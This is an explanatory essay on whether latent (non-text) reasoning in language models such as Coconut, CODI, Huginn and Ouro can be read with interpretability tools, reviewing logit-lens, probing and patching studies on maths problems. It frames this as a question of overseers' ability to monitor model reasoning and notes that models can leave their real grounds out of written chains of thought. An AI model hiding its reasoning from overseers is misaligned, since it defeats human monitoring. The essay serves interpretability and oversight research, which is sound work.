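# Will latent reasoning become harder to interpret as models grow and are trained on broader tasks?

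## What is latent reasoning, and how can it be read?

Latent reasoning is the part of a language model's problem-solving that takes place in vectors (long lists of numbers) and never appears as text. Before answering, most reasoning models in public use write out intermediate steps that people can read. A smaller, mostly experimental group does some or all of this work internally. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (December 2025), Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues recovered much of the hidden arithmetic of a one-billion-parameter model that solves school maths problems. They warned that recovering such reasoning may get harder with "more capable models trained on broader tasks".

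How much a model reasons without writing it down is a separate question from whether people can recover that reasoning from the model's internals. A model might do a lot of unwritten reasoning that is easy to read, or a small amount that nobody can decipher.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model often used in this research because it is small and open, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In the largest version of GPT-2, this vector holds 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP, which transforms the vector at one position. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden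 state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives; it adds something to it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

where hₗ is the hidden state going into layer l and Fₗ is what the layer computes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a shared channel through which all the layers communicate. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. The stream also has no built-in axes. Rotate it, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model behaves exactly as before. So nothing strictly obliges a model to store the number 8, halfway through its layers,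 in a format that its output matrix could translate.

### Why overseers want reasoning in writing

Even an ordinary model does a little latent reasoning, since all its layers run before it produces each token. But the number of layers limits how many steps can build on each other in one pass. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, gets around this limit because the model takes each token it writes back in as input and runs its layers again.

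In a problem from Cywinski and colleagues, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each current member recruits 2 people. The task is to find how many members the team has now. The written steps are 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. Once "8" is in the text, the model's next pass can start from it.

Overseers can also inspect a chain like this. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) describes it as a signal that lets them catch misbehaviour and step in before a harmful action. The overseer can be a person or a weaker AI model that developers trust more, as the advocacy post *What is neuralese?* points out ("neuralese" is slang for latent reasoning). Monitorability usually means how well an overseer can identify relevant aspects of a model's behaviour from what the overseer can observe. Written chains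 provide imperfect monitorability because a model can leave the real grounds for its answer out of the text. Without the text, though, overseers can examine only the model's behaviour and its internals.

The appeal of reasoning without text is speed and, in theory, capacity. In an ordinary model, the last layer's result gets back to the first layer only through the chosen token. A choice among 50,257 tokens carries at most about 16 bits, while a vector of 1,600 numbers at 16-bit precision takes up 25,600 bits. It is much less clear whether any current model uses that extra capacity.

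### Continuous-thought models

A continuous-thought model produces a series of latent vectors before it answers, where a latent vector is an internal state that returns to the model in place of a written token. The best-known example is Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built at Meta. Write hₜ for the last-layer hidden state at position t, W for the output matrix and e for the embedding lookup. Then:

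- in writing, the model picks a token xₜ₊₁ using softmax(W hₜ), and the next input is e(xₜ₊₁);
- in latent mode, the model picks no token, and the next input is hₜ itself.

A special marker after the question switches latent mode on, and another switches it off. Hao and colleagues tried letting a small classifier decide when to stop, but found that a fixed number of latent vectors worked about as well, and mostly used that.

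The change to the architecture is small. Training is harder, because nobody knows what the right latent vectors are. Coconut starts with written solutions and replaces their steps with latent vectors in stages, using two vectors per step for grade-school maths. On the team problem, the model would first learn from the full written solution. In the next stage, two latent vectors would replace "3 + 5 = 8", and the model would still have to write "8 × 2 = 16" and the rest. Then four latent vectors would replace the first two steps, and finally six would replace all three, leaving only the answer as text.

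The loss (the error that training reduces) is calculated only on the text that remains. Hao and colleagues stress that a latent vector is therefore trained to help predict what comes later, not to compress the step it replaced. It could be useful without resembling "8". Training in stages made a large difference to accuracy. On GSM8k, a standard set of school maths problems, GPT-2 trained with Coconut got 34.1 per cent right with the stages and 14.4 per cent when training went straight to the final stage. A model that answered with no intermediate reasoning got 16.5 per cent.

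CODI, which Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, introduced, drops the stages. One model learns two jobs at once. As "teacher" it writes out the chain of thought and the answer; as "student" it produces six latent vectors and then the answer. A third part of the loss ties the two together:

L = α L(teacher) + β L(student) + γ L(alignment)

The alignment term compares hidden states at a single token, the one immediately before the answer (the colon in "The answer is:"). At every layer, it measures the distance between the hidden state after written reasoning and the one after latent reasoning, and training reduces that distance by changing only the student's side. The idea is that written reasoning shifts this hidden state in a way that encodes the result, so a student that reproduces the shift has learned the reasoning too. Without the alignment term, CODI's GSM8k accuracy on GPT-2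 fell from 43.7 to 24.5 per cent. Unlike Coconut, CODI also passes each latent vector through a small extra network before feeding it back.

Shen and colleagues delete the last written step from CODI's training chains, because otherwise the teacher can copy the result without reasoning. When they kept the step, accuracy fell to 31.7 per cent. For the team problem, the chain would stop at 16. We should therefore not expect to find 24 in CODI's latent vectors, and its absence is little evidence of how opaque they are.

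Both methods start from models that learned from text and train them using written solutions. This gives their latent vectors a language prior, meaning some tendency to stay close to the representations of ordinary words. Cywinski and colleagues judge this prior to be relatively weak in CODI, and indeed no term in CODI's loss compares a latent vector with a word.

### Looped models

A looped model gets its extra computation from depth. It applies the same layers several times for each token, so the hidden state goes round again before the model produces anything. If the model has some layers that run once and others that run T times, then

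effective depth = fixed layers + T × looped layers

Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained on 800 billion tokens, has two layers at the front (the prelude), a core of four that it loops, and two at the end (the coda). With 32 loops its effective depth is 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132. In symbols:

- e = P(x): the prelude embeds the text;
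- s₀ is random noise;
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁): the core updates the state, receiving the embedded text afresh each time;
- p = C(sᵣ): after r loops the coda turns the state into next-token probabilities.

Starting the loop from a random state and repeatedly feeding in the text help it converge towards the same state wherever it began. During training, the number of loops varies randomly around an average of 32 so that the model still works when it is later run for more loops.

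Ouro, a model from ByteDance, runs its whole stack of layers repeatedly. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2025) describes versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The larger has 48 layers and by default runs them four times, for an effective depth of 192. Ouro also has an exit gate, which gives a probability of stopping after each loop. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the cumulative probability of having stopped is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 would end the computation after the second loop. This lets Ouro use fewer loops on easy tokens than on hard ones.

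Unlike Coconut and CODI, these models learn to loop during their main training on ordinary text, without needing worked solutions. They can also still write a chain of thought, doing extra unwritten computation for each word. They differ in a way that matters for reading them. Ouro's training scores a next-token prediction after every loop, which pushes the state at the end of each loop toward a form the output layer can decode. In Huginn, the coda always comes between the loop and the output, so training doesn't directly push the loop's states toward such a form.

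### Tools for reading hidden states

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the model, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's own output matrix as if the computation had finished. The result is a ranked list of the vocabulary words that the state most resembles. Run on CODI's six latent vectors for the team problem, it gives roughly this:

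| Latent vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens readout | nothing clear | nothing clear | 8 | nothing clear | 16 | nothing clear |

Two subtotals stand out, at the positions where Cywinski and colleagues found them across many such problems. Most of the rest is low-probability clutter. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) shows a similar sample readout for Coconut, except that the final answer also appears. That fits Coconut's training, which replaces every written step, including the last.

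A clear readout from the logit lens suggests what a model is representing, but an unreadable one is only weak evidence that the information is absent. Nostalgebraist noted that a model could rotate its vectors at each layer, lose no information, and leave the lens showing gibberish. Something like this happens in practice. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the lens failed to elicit plausible predictions from several model families. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. The lens also can't show an idea that no token in the model's vocabulary expresses.

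Belrose and colleagues' own tool, the tuned lens, adds a learned translation for each layer before the output matrix:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Training fits the matrix Aₗ and the offset bₗ so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This corrects for changes in format between layers, and it gave better predictions than the plain lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters. But because the translation is trained to match the final prediction, it may learn to ignore an 8 that the model is storing for later and is not about to output. Also, in a continuous-thought model, the last layer's output at a latent position is not a word prediction.

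A probe is a small classifier or linear map that researchers train to predict a chosen fact from hidden states. They might collect thousands of variants of the team problem, label each with its first subtotal, and train a probe to recover that number from the third latent vector. If the probe succeeds on new problems, the subtotal is decodable, meaning that a tool can extract it. Researchers have to think of the subtotal beforehand, because a probe finds only the facts it is trained to predict. A probe that is too powerful can also compute the subtotal itself. Given a vector that stores only 3 and 5, it may learn to add them. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes this as the risk that larger probes "learn the task". Researchers therefore prefer simple linear probes, although *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review by Yonatan Belinkov, cautions that some of the usual inferences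 from probe accuracy are better supported than others.

To find out whether the model depends on a piece of information, researchers have to change its internal states. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines the technique as overwriting an internal state during one run with a state saved from a different run and observing the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. Researchers then run the Colosseum sentence again with one hidden state replaced by one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards Paris, that state was enough to carry the difference between the two runs.

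In the team problem, suppose the fifth latent vector holds 16 and someone replaces it with one that holds 18, taken from other problems. If the model uses the vector, its answer should change from 24 to 26, because it would add its own 8 to the transplanted 18. This prediction is much more specific than "the answer will change", since a random vector might also change the answer by disrupting the computation.

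When patching has no effect, the conclusion is weaker. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output to mean that the information was stored elsewhere, but the model may store it in two places or recompute it from the 3, 5 and 2 still in the question. Patching one site at a time can also miss interactions between sites. In an idealised setting, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates that this approach cannot detect 30 per cent of the dimensions of a class of cubic functions when two sites are involved, and 71.4 per cent when five are. A computation shared by six latent vectors could involve such interactions.

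The last tool, the sparse autoencoder, needs no list of facts to look for. It is a small network that rebuilds each hidden state from a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, under a penalty that keeps most of the dictionary switched off at any one time:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with most of the f's at zero

The dictionary usually has many more directions than the vector has dimensions, because models are thought to pack many signals into few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the residual stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one. Researchers label each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. For example, one direction might activate whenever a running total reaches 8. But the label is a guess from examples, the reconstruction always leaves something out, and an active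 direction need not affect the answer. A dictionary trained on hidden states from ordinary text may also fit latent vectors badly.

### Decodable is not the same as used

Patching is the only one of these tools that directly tests whether the model uses the information in its hidden states. The information a model holds can differ widely from the information it uses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) recounts that probes have recovered the correct answer from the hidden states of models that then output a wrong one. More generally, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

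A tiny example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows how complete the separation can be. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1, and let the hidden state R simply equal Z. The model gives option zero a score of 0 and option one a score of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1. Option zero always wins, so the output never varies, yet anyone who looks at the losing score can tell the right label every time. In terms of entropy H, which measures remaining uncertainty,

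H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where S stands for the scores and Ẑ for the model's choice. Each step towards the output can lose information about the label and cannot create any. A probe on hidden states may therefore find plenty that never reaches the answer.

A cruder check is to cut the sequence of latent vectors short and see whether the answer changes. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this with Coconut and CODI and found that the models rarely needed any of their latent vectors on two sets of logic puzzles. Even a detailed reading of those vectors would therefore have explained almost nothing about the answers.

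### Three senses of "harder to interpret"

The claim that larger or more broadly trained models will be harder to interpret can mean three things. The first is that less information can be decoded. On the team problem, for example, researchers might find no trace of 8 or 16 in a bigger model's latent vectors with any tool they try. The second is that the model uses less of the information that can be decoded. The logit lens might show 8 and 16 as plainly as before, but swapping the 16 for an 18 would leave the answer at 24 because the model now computes it elsewhere. The third is that getting the same result takes more effort. The logit lens might show neither number, while a probe trained on ten thousand labelled examples still finds both.

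With a single measurement, it is easy to mistake one of these for another. A falling logit lens score may reflect only a change of format, which a learned translation would undo, rather than lost information. A probe score may also hold steady after the model has stopped relying on what the probe finds. Effort is hard to hold fixed too, because a larger probe on a larger model may succeed partly by doing the sum itself. Readability here therefore means the share of the computation a model actually uses that a person can recover with a stated tool and a stated amount of effort. By that standard, a readout of 8 and 16 counts only if the model uses those numbers, and a comparison between a small model and a large one must include the effort that went into reading each.

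## What has been read in small models that solve maths problems, and do the readings hold up?

Cywinski and colleagues studied a single model in a short, time-boxed research sprint. They trained a version of CODI on top of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with ten passes over about 40 million tokens. The model runs six latent steps before it answers. They count seven latent vectors, because the marker that switches on latent mode also produces one. They used the logit lens and patching to interpret the model, and later work has challenged the logit lens results much more than the patching results.

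### Do the latent vectors help at all?

Reading the latent vectors is worthwhile only if they help the model reach its answers. Shen and colleagues measured their contribution by comparing CODI with a separate model fine-tuned to answer directly. On Llama 3.2 1B, CODI got 55.6 per cent of GSM8k problems right and the direct-answer model got 30.9 per cent. Cywinski and colleagues object that CODI, in its role as teacher, is also trained to write out worked solutions, while the direct-answer model is never trained on any. That extra training could account for some or all of the 25-point gap.

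To fix this, they trained one model that works in three modes. Depending on the markers after the question, it answers immediately, writes a chain of thought first, or produces latent vectors first. All three modes share the same weights and training, so the direct mode is a fairer baseline for the latent one. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MultiArith and SVAMP are two other sets of school arithmetic problems, and CommonsenseQA is a test of everyday knowledge.

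| Mode | GSM8k | CommonsenseQA | MultiArith | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 36.72 | 67.19 | 67.78 | 45.77 |
| Written chain of thought | 42.10 | 64.78 | 80.37 | 48.50 |
| Latent vectors | 41.60 | 66.94 | 83.33 | 48.50 |
| Gain from latent vectors | +4.88 | −0.25 | +15.55 | +2.73 |

On GSM8k, the gain from the latent vectors is about a fifth of the gap that Shen and colleagues reported, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different training data. The latent vectors help a lot on MultiArith and only a little on SVAMP. In direct mode, the model reaches 88 per cent of its latent-mode score on GSM8k, so it can do without the latent vectors on most of the GSM8k problems it gets right.

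Cywinski and colleagues call their model "a small model trained only to solve math tasks", but its training data included CommonsenseQA as well as GSM8k, so its training was slightly broader than that description suggests. The team could still read the latent vectors on maths problems. This is very weak evidence about the effect of broader training, though, because nobody examined what the vectors hold when the question is about everyday life. Latent vectors also brought no gain on those questions (the difference of 0.25 points in the CommonsenseQA column is smaller than the margin of error).

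### Two subtotals, in the third and fifth vectors

To read the latent steps, the researchers wrote 20 story-problem templates, including the one about the growing team, and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10 to make 1,000 prompts. Each problem takes three steps to solve, so it has two subtotals before the answer. When they varied the number of latent steps the model could take, accuracy jumped at the fifth step and was highest there. A sixth step didn't improve accuracy, even though the model had always had six in training.

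Across all the prompts, the logit lens gave the two subtotals a high probability in the third and fifth latent vectors, even on problems that the model answered incorrectly. This makes sense because CODI's latent vectors don't include the last step. The model does the final addition afterwards and can still make a mistake there, so an overseer who clearly reads the subtotals 8 and 16 can't be sure that the model will answer 24.

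A later blog post, *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi*, repeats the reading of the team problem on the model that Cywinski and colleagues released. The plain logit lens again shows 8 and 16. The post reports that a tuned lens finds the final answer in the latent vectors, but the post gives that answer as 10 when it is 24, so this result is of little use.

### Swapping one subtotal for another

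To test whether the model depends on the 8 and the 16, Cywinski and colleagues put ten combinations of numbers into each of the 20 templates and overwrote one latent vector at a time. They replaced it with the average vector from other problems with the same subtotals, the average from problems with different subtotals, or a random vector. Averaging over many problems that share the subtotal 16 should preserve the 16 and blur nearly everything else, such as whether a problem is about teams, books or coins.

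Replacing the third and fifth vectors with averages from problems with the same subtotals left accuracy unchanged, while averages from problems with different subtotals cut it noticeably. So these vectors hold the subtotals in a form that carries over from one story to another. In the other positions, neither kind of average affected accuracy. Replacing the last two vectors with random ones didn't lower it either, which suggests that the model no longer uses its latent vectors once it has processed the second subtotal.

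The team also tried to steer the answer, to check that patching did more than disrupt the model. They built an average vector for each possible second subtotal, put it in the fifth position, and checked whether the model gave the answer that followed from that subtotal, such as 26 for a transplanted 18. The model almost never gave that answer without patching. It did so far more often with the average vector than with no patching or a random vector. This held whether the average came from the same template or from different ones, and when they patched the hidden states at every layer of the fifth position.

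The team concedes that the rate was "not very high". The patch changes one latent vector, but the question still contains the numbers 3, 5 and 2, which the model can make some use of directly. The team also found partial traces of both the subtotals and the final answer in the hidden states for the question, before any latent step. The model therefore seems to have two routes to the answer, and patching the fifth vector blocks only one.

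Their last experiment tried to stop the model from taking the numbers directly from the question. For each template, they averaged the question's hidden states over 50 versions with different numbers. This left something like a team that grows twice by unspecified amounts, and the model almost never got the right answer. When they then supplied the problem's own original latent vectors, accuracy recovered to about 20 per cent, against a normal 55 per cent. Averaged latent vectors from other problems restored accuracy by the same amount if they had the same subtotals, but not at all if the subtotals were wrong.

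The most informative result in the study is the match between the original vectors and the averages, which suggests that the two subtotals are nearly everything the latent vectors contribute on these problems. But 20 per cent accuracy is far below 55. The final sum in the team problem, 8 + 16, needs nothing more from the question, so a model that reasoned entirely through its latent vectors should have kept most of its accuracy. Perhaps the model normally uses the question's numbers as well, or perhaps the averaged question disrupts it in some other way. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

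### Storing steps and computing steps

*Scratchpad Thinking*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports a concurrent study by another group of CODI on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). Cywinski and colleagues learned of it only late in their own research. The paper uses attention patterns, probes built on sparse autoencoders, and patching to argue that CODI stores numbers at even-numbered steps and carries out operations on them at odd-numbered steps. Two interventions support this. Altering numerical features did the most damage at the storage steps, and when the group forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after each computation step.

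Both studies find numbers at alternating positions and find that the model depends on them. Cywinski and colleagues call the results "largely consistent". They take the agreement as a sign that their finding is not specific to one set-up, because the two groups used different base models and prepared their training data differently.

The positions match less well. Cywinski and colleagues found the subtotals, and the damage from patching, at the third and fifth vectors, whereas the storage steps in *Scratchpad Thinking* are even-numbered. If *Scratchpad Thinking* counts from zero, its steps 2 and 4 are the third and fifth vectors, and there is no conflict. If it counts from one, the two studies disagree about which vectors are vulnerable.

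The accounts also disagree about what the steps between the stores do, which renumbering would not fix. *Scratchpad Thinking* argues that these steps do the arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarise this as the model locating the operands in one latent vector and calculating with them in the next. But Cywinski and colleagues replaced the vectors between the subtotals with averages from problems with different numbers, without reducing accuracy. If those vectors take part in the arithmetic, what they contribute can't be specific to the numbers in the problem. Cywinski and colleagues guess that they represent "some general math-related computations", and a null result can't support a much more specific claim.

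### The same numbers appear without latent reasoning

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) pose the main challenge to this picture in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They accept that the numbers are there, but test whether we can learn from them how latent reasoning works. To do this they use matched controls, which are comparison models trained in the same way as the studied model but without the mechanism under test.

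They trained GPT-2 small with CODI and with Coconut, once on GSM8k and once on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require following a chain of relations through a graph. They also trained a pause-token model, which goes through the same staged training as Coconut and has the same number of extra positions before the answer, but fills those positions with fixed, learned tokens. No hidden state returns to the input, so this model has no latent vectors in the sense used here. Another control keeps Coconut's feedback but trains on a stage other than the current one in 30 per cent of updates. For the readouts, they also forced the extra positions on two other GPT-2 models, one trained only to write out its solutions and one with no training on the task.

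For arithmetic, they measure how often the logit lens, applied to a given position, yields a number that appears as an intermediate result in the correct written solution. The figures below give this hit rate on GSM8k as percentages, counting positions from zero.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 75.1 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 0.4 | 70.8 | 0.5 | 70.1 | 41.5 |
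| Coconut | 29.4 | 73.0 | 19.7 | 71.6 | 30.4 | 64.8 | 29.2 | 45.4 |
| Pause tokens | 65.4 | 65.6 | 64.3 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| Written solutions only | 51.6 | 7.1 | 40.6 | 10.3 | 39.4 | 12.1 | 36.2 | 28.2 |
| No task training | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

CODI's hits alternate very sharply, falling on the even positions when counting from zero. This supports the idea that the two 2025 studies differ only in their numbering. But the pause-token model, which has no feedback, has the highest overall hit rate. The model trained only to write out its solutions shows a blurred version of the same alternation, even though it was never trained in latent reasoning. Aswal and colleagues suggest that this structure comes from training on written solutions. In their sample readouts, CODI's other positions decode to formatting marks, so the pattern may partly reflect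 how results and punctuation alternate in a written sum.

Hit rates are also a weak indicator of how well a model solves problems. The pause-token model's positions are easier to decode than CODI's, but it gets only 26.4 per cent of the problems right, against CODI's 41.8. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to use the logit lens to gauge how much reasoning a model does internally.

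Finding an 8 in the pause-token model is less of a problem for the claim that CODI stores 8 and uses it. A pause token still passes through all of GPT-2's layers and can draw on everything before it, so the pause-token model can work out 3 + 5 at one of its positions without any feedback. An 8 in CODI therefore doesn't have to be a product of latent reasoning, but CODI may still use it.

Another argument by Aswal and colleagues seems weaker. They score each position against the same-numbered step in the written solution, and the score falls steeply at later positions. For CODI, it falls from 63.9 per cent at position 0 to 15.3 at position 2 and 3.2 at position 4. They take the drop as evidence against an orderly scratchpad. But a model with 8 in its third vector and 16 in its fifth would score zero by this rule, even though it has the right numbers in the right order. Many school problems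 also have too few steps to fill the later positions.

The logic puzzles also cast doubt on a well-known claim about Coconut. Hao and colleagues had interpreted its latent vectors as a kind of breadth-first search, in which the model considers several branches of the graph at once and gradually concentrates on the ones that lead to the target. To look for this, researchers stop the model after some number of latent vectors, make it continue in text with the word "Every", and calculate the probability that it would write each candidate name next. Each name's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

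The pause-token model shows the pattern as well as Coconut does. After four positions, its top-ranked candidate was correct in 97.3 per cent of cases, against 92.9 per cent for Coconut. In the version with disturbed lessons, the trend reversed, and the figure fell from 90.7 per cent at the start to 70.9 per cent after four latent vectors. That model still feeds its hidden states back, so the apparent search depends much more on the order of the lessons than on latent reasoning.

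### Removing the latent vectors

Aswal and colleagues then deleted the latent vectors, or the pause tokens, when the models were answering test questions. These are the accuracies in per cent before and after:

| Model | Logic puzzles, intact | Logic puzzles, removed | GSM8k, intact | GSM8k, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
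| Coconut, disturbed lessons | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

On the logic puzzles, CODI and Coconut did as well without latent vectors as with them. This agrees with what Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw when they cut the sequence short. On arithmetic the vectors matter a great deal. Coconut loses more than three-quarters of its accuracy, and CODI loses about two-fifths. (The paper's statistical appendix has 24.8 for CODI after removal, a small discrepancy that changes nothing.)

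The pause-token row shows that a model can rely little on positions from which a correct intermediate number can often be decoded. Decoding succeeds 62 per cent of the time, but removing the positions lowers the model's score by only five points. For Coconut, the figures are 45 per cent and 28 points.

These drops probably overstate how much of the reasoning the latent vectors do. In training, Coconut and CODI always had latent vectors before a latent-mode answer, so they may do worse simply because the vectors are missing. The three-mode model of Cywinski and colleagues, which was also trained to answer directly, scored only 4.9 points lower on GSM8k when it did so, while CODI lost 16 points in this experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the base models differ, but it suggests that dependence on latent vectors is partly a result of how a model was trained.

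The oddest result in the table supports the same conclusion. Coconut trained with disturbed lessons gets better at arithmetic when its latent vectors are removed, improving from 30.8 to 39.1 per cent. A likely explanation, though the paper doesn't test it, is that the mixed lessons kept the model in practice at the early stages, in which it writes out its steps. Without latent vectors, it may just go back to writing them out. Its score is then close to the 41.9 per cent of the GPT-2 that learned only written solutions.

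### Where the influence lies

A model that manages without its latent vectors might still use them when they are present. To test this, Aswal and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of patching that tries to repair a spoiled run. They first run the model on a problem and record its hidden states. Then they run it on a different problem with a different answer, which counts as the corrupted run. Finally they repeat the corrupted run with some of the recorded states put back, and measure how far the output returns to the original. The score is

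recovery = 1 − D(patched) / D(corrupted)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities are from those in the original run. A score of 1 means that the patch restored the original output completely, and 0 means that it did nothing.

On arithmetic, Coconut's average divergence in the corrupted run was 10.2. Restoring all of its latent vectors together, at the layer where this worked best, reduced it to 3.2, a recovery of about 69 per cent, so the latent vectors from the original problem could largely override a question about something else. Restoring the whole question instead reduced the divergence only to 4.9. For CODI, restoring the question worked better, recovering about 60 per cent compared with about 48 per cent for the latent vectors. This fits the two routes that Cywinski and colleagues found, with part of the answer passing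 through the latent vectors and part coming straight from the question.

Restoring a single latent vector recovered much less, at most about 40 per cent in Coconut and 23 per cent in CODI. We should therefore expect roughly the modest success that Cywinski and colleagues had with single-vector patches. Restoring the pause tokens together recovered about 43 per cent, even though the model barely needs them. On the logic puzzles, restoring latent vectors recovered almost nothing, while restoring the question recovered around 90 per cent.

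The team also investigated which directions in a latent vector affect the answer. GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 dimensions, and a small nudge in most directions hardly affects the answer. For each position, they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the latent vector on many problems. Each gradient gives the direction in which a nudge would change the loss fastest. They stacked these gradients into a matrix and used a standard decomposition to find the smallest set of directions that accounts for 95 per cent of the gradients' total strength. They call the space spanned by these directions the gradient subspace.

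The subspaces were small, averaging 127 directions for Coconut and 36 for CODI on arithmetic, and 12 and 33 on the logic puzzles. Aswal and colleagues then deleted only the part of each latent vector that lies in the subspace. Coconut's accuracy on GSM8k fell from 35.7 to 9.2 per cent, nearly as much as when they removed the whole vectors. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 34.6 per cent. CODI's accuracy fell only from 41.8 to 35.7 per cent, and deleting random directions again made almost no difference. About a sixth of Coconut's dimensions therefore carry most of the vectors' influence. In CODI, deleting the subspace lowers accuracy only about a third as much as removing the vectors does, so the rest of their influence must lie elsewhere or depend on combinations that this linear method misses.

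In CODI, the number of important directions also alternates, with subspaces of 51, 14, 64, 18, 57 and 13 directions at positions 0 to 5. The large subspaces are at the positions where the logit lens finds numbers. Aswal and colleagues don't point this out, and a larger subspace doesn't necessarily have a stronger influence. But the match suggests that CODI's alternation is more than an artefact of the logit lens, because the gradients are calculated from the answer, without decoding the latent vectors into words.

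On the logic puzzles, deleting the subspace had no effect, but multiplying that part of Coconut's latent vectors by 100 changed 34 per cent of its answers, against about 1 per cent for random directions. The team concludes that a model's use of its latent vectors is a matter of degree, and that a vector the model can do without may still be able to influence it. This seems right, although multiplying by 100 produces states that the model would never reach on its own. On arithmetic, greatly amplifying random directions changed as many of Coconut's answers as amplifying the subspace did, and far more of CODI's. Locating the influence also doesn't reveal what the 127 directions in Coconut represent.

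### Which of the 2025 findings survive

Aswal and colleagues describe the earlier evidence for a scratchpad in CODI as "largely single-task and observational". The single-task criticism is fair, but "observational" fits the logit lens results and understates the patching evidence. Cywinski and colleagues put a different second subtotal into the fifth vector, and the answer changed to the value that this subtotal implied. They had changed the model's internal state and correctly predicted the effect. Finding similar numbers in a pause-token model does not invalidate that result.

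Newer experiments in *SCIT* (2026) strengthen the causal claim. They test CODI on GPT-2 with story problems about balls, books and coins. At latent step 6, researchers replaced the hidden state and part of the cache, which stores information from each position at every layer for later positions to use through attention. When the replacement came from a different kind of story but had exactly the right values, the model gave the predicted new answer in 97 per cent of 600 samples. It never gave that answer when the replacement matched only some of the values, and it gave it in under 2 per cent of samples when the replacement was random. Patching the cache alone worked about as well as patching both.

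This effect is far stronger than the one Cywinski and colleagues obtained, though they used a different base model, different problems and a different intervention. At least for GPT-2, it removes the worry that the patches only slightly influence a process that happens elsewhere. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) also finds that, for short chains of artificial calculations, the intermediate states it can decode from CODI causally affect the result.

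The evidence therefore supports the claim that CODI stores subtotals in its latent vectors and uses them, but not the broader claim that latent reasoning works by alternating between storage and computation. Coconut alternates in the opposite order, and a model with no latent training alternates faintly. The strict alternation disappears in Aswal and colleagues' own CODI model, built on Llama 3.2 1B, the same base model that Cywinski and colleagues used. The positions of the subtotals seem specific to one trained model and one kind of problem, so an overseer who learned to look in the third and fifth vectors might have to locate the subtotals again after the next training run.

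Cywinski and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up made the model's reasoning easier to read. They knew in advance that each problem had exactly two subtotals, what those subtotals were, and that each was a number from a small range, so they could look for a specific number, such as 8, and recognise it. In ordinary questions, the intermediate steps may be ambiguous or may not be numbers at all. This is one reason the researchers expect larger and more broadly trained models to be harder to read.

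Even on their own problems, the reading is incomplete. It identifies two quantities that the model uses, and those quantities restore a little over a third of its normal accuracy when the question's numbers are missing. It doesn't explain how the layers turn an 8 and a 2 into a 16, or what the other latent vectors contain. Swapping subtotals in the pause-token model would best connect the two lines of work. Aswal and colleagues did not try this, so we don't know whether transplanting an 18 would change the answer from 24 to 26 there too.

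## Why might larger and more broadly trained models be harder to read?

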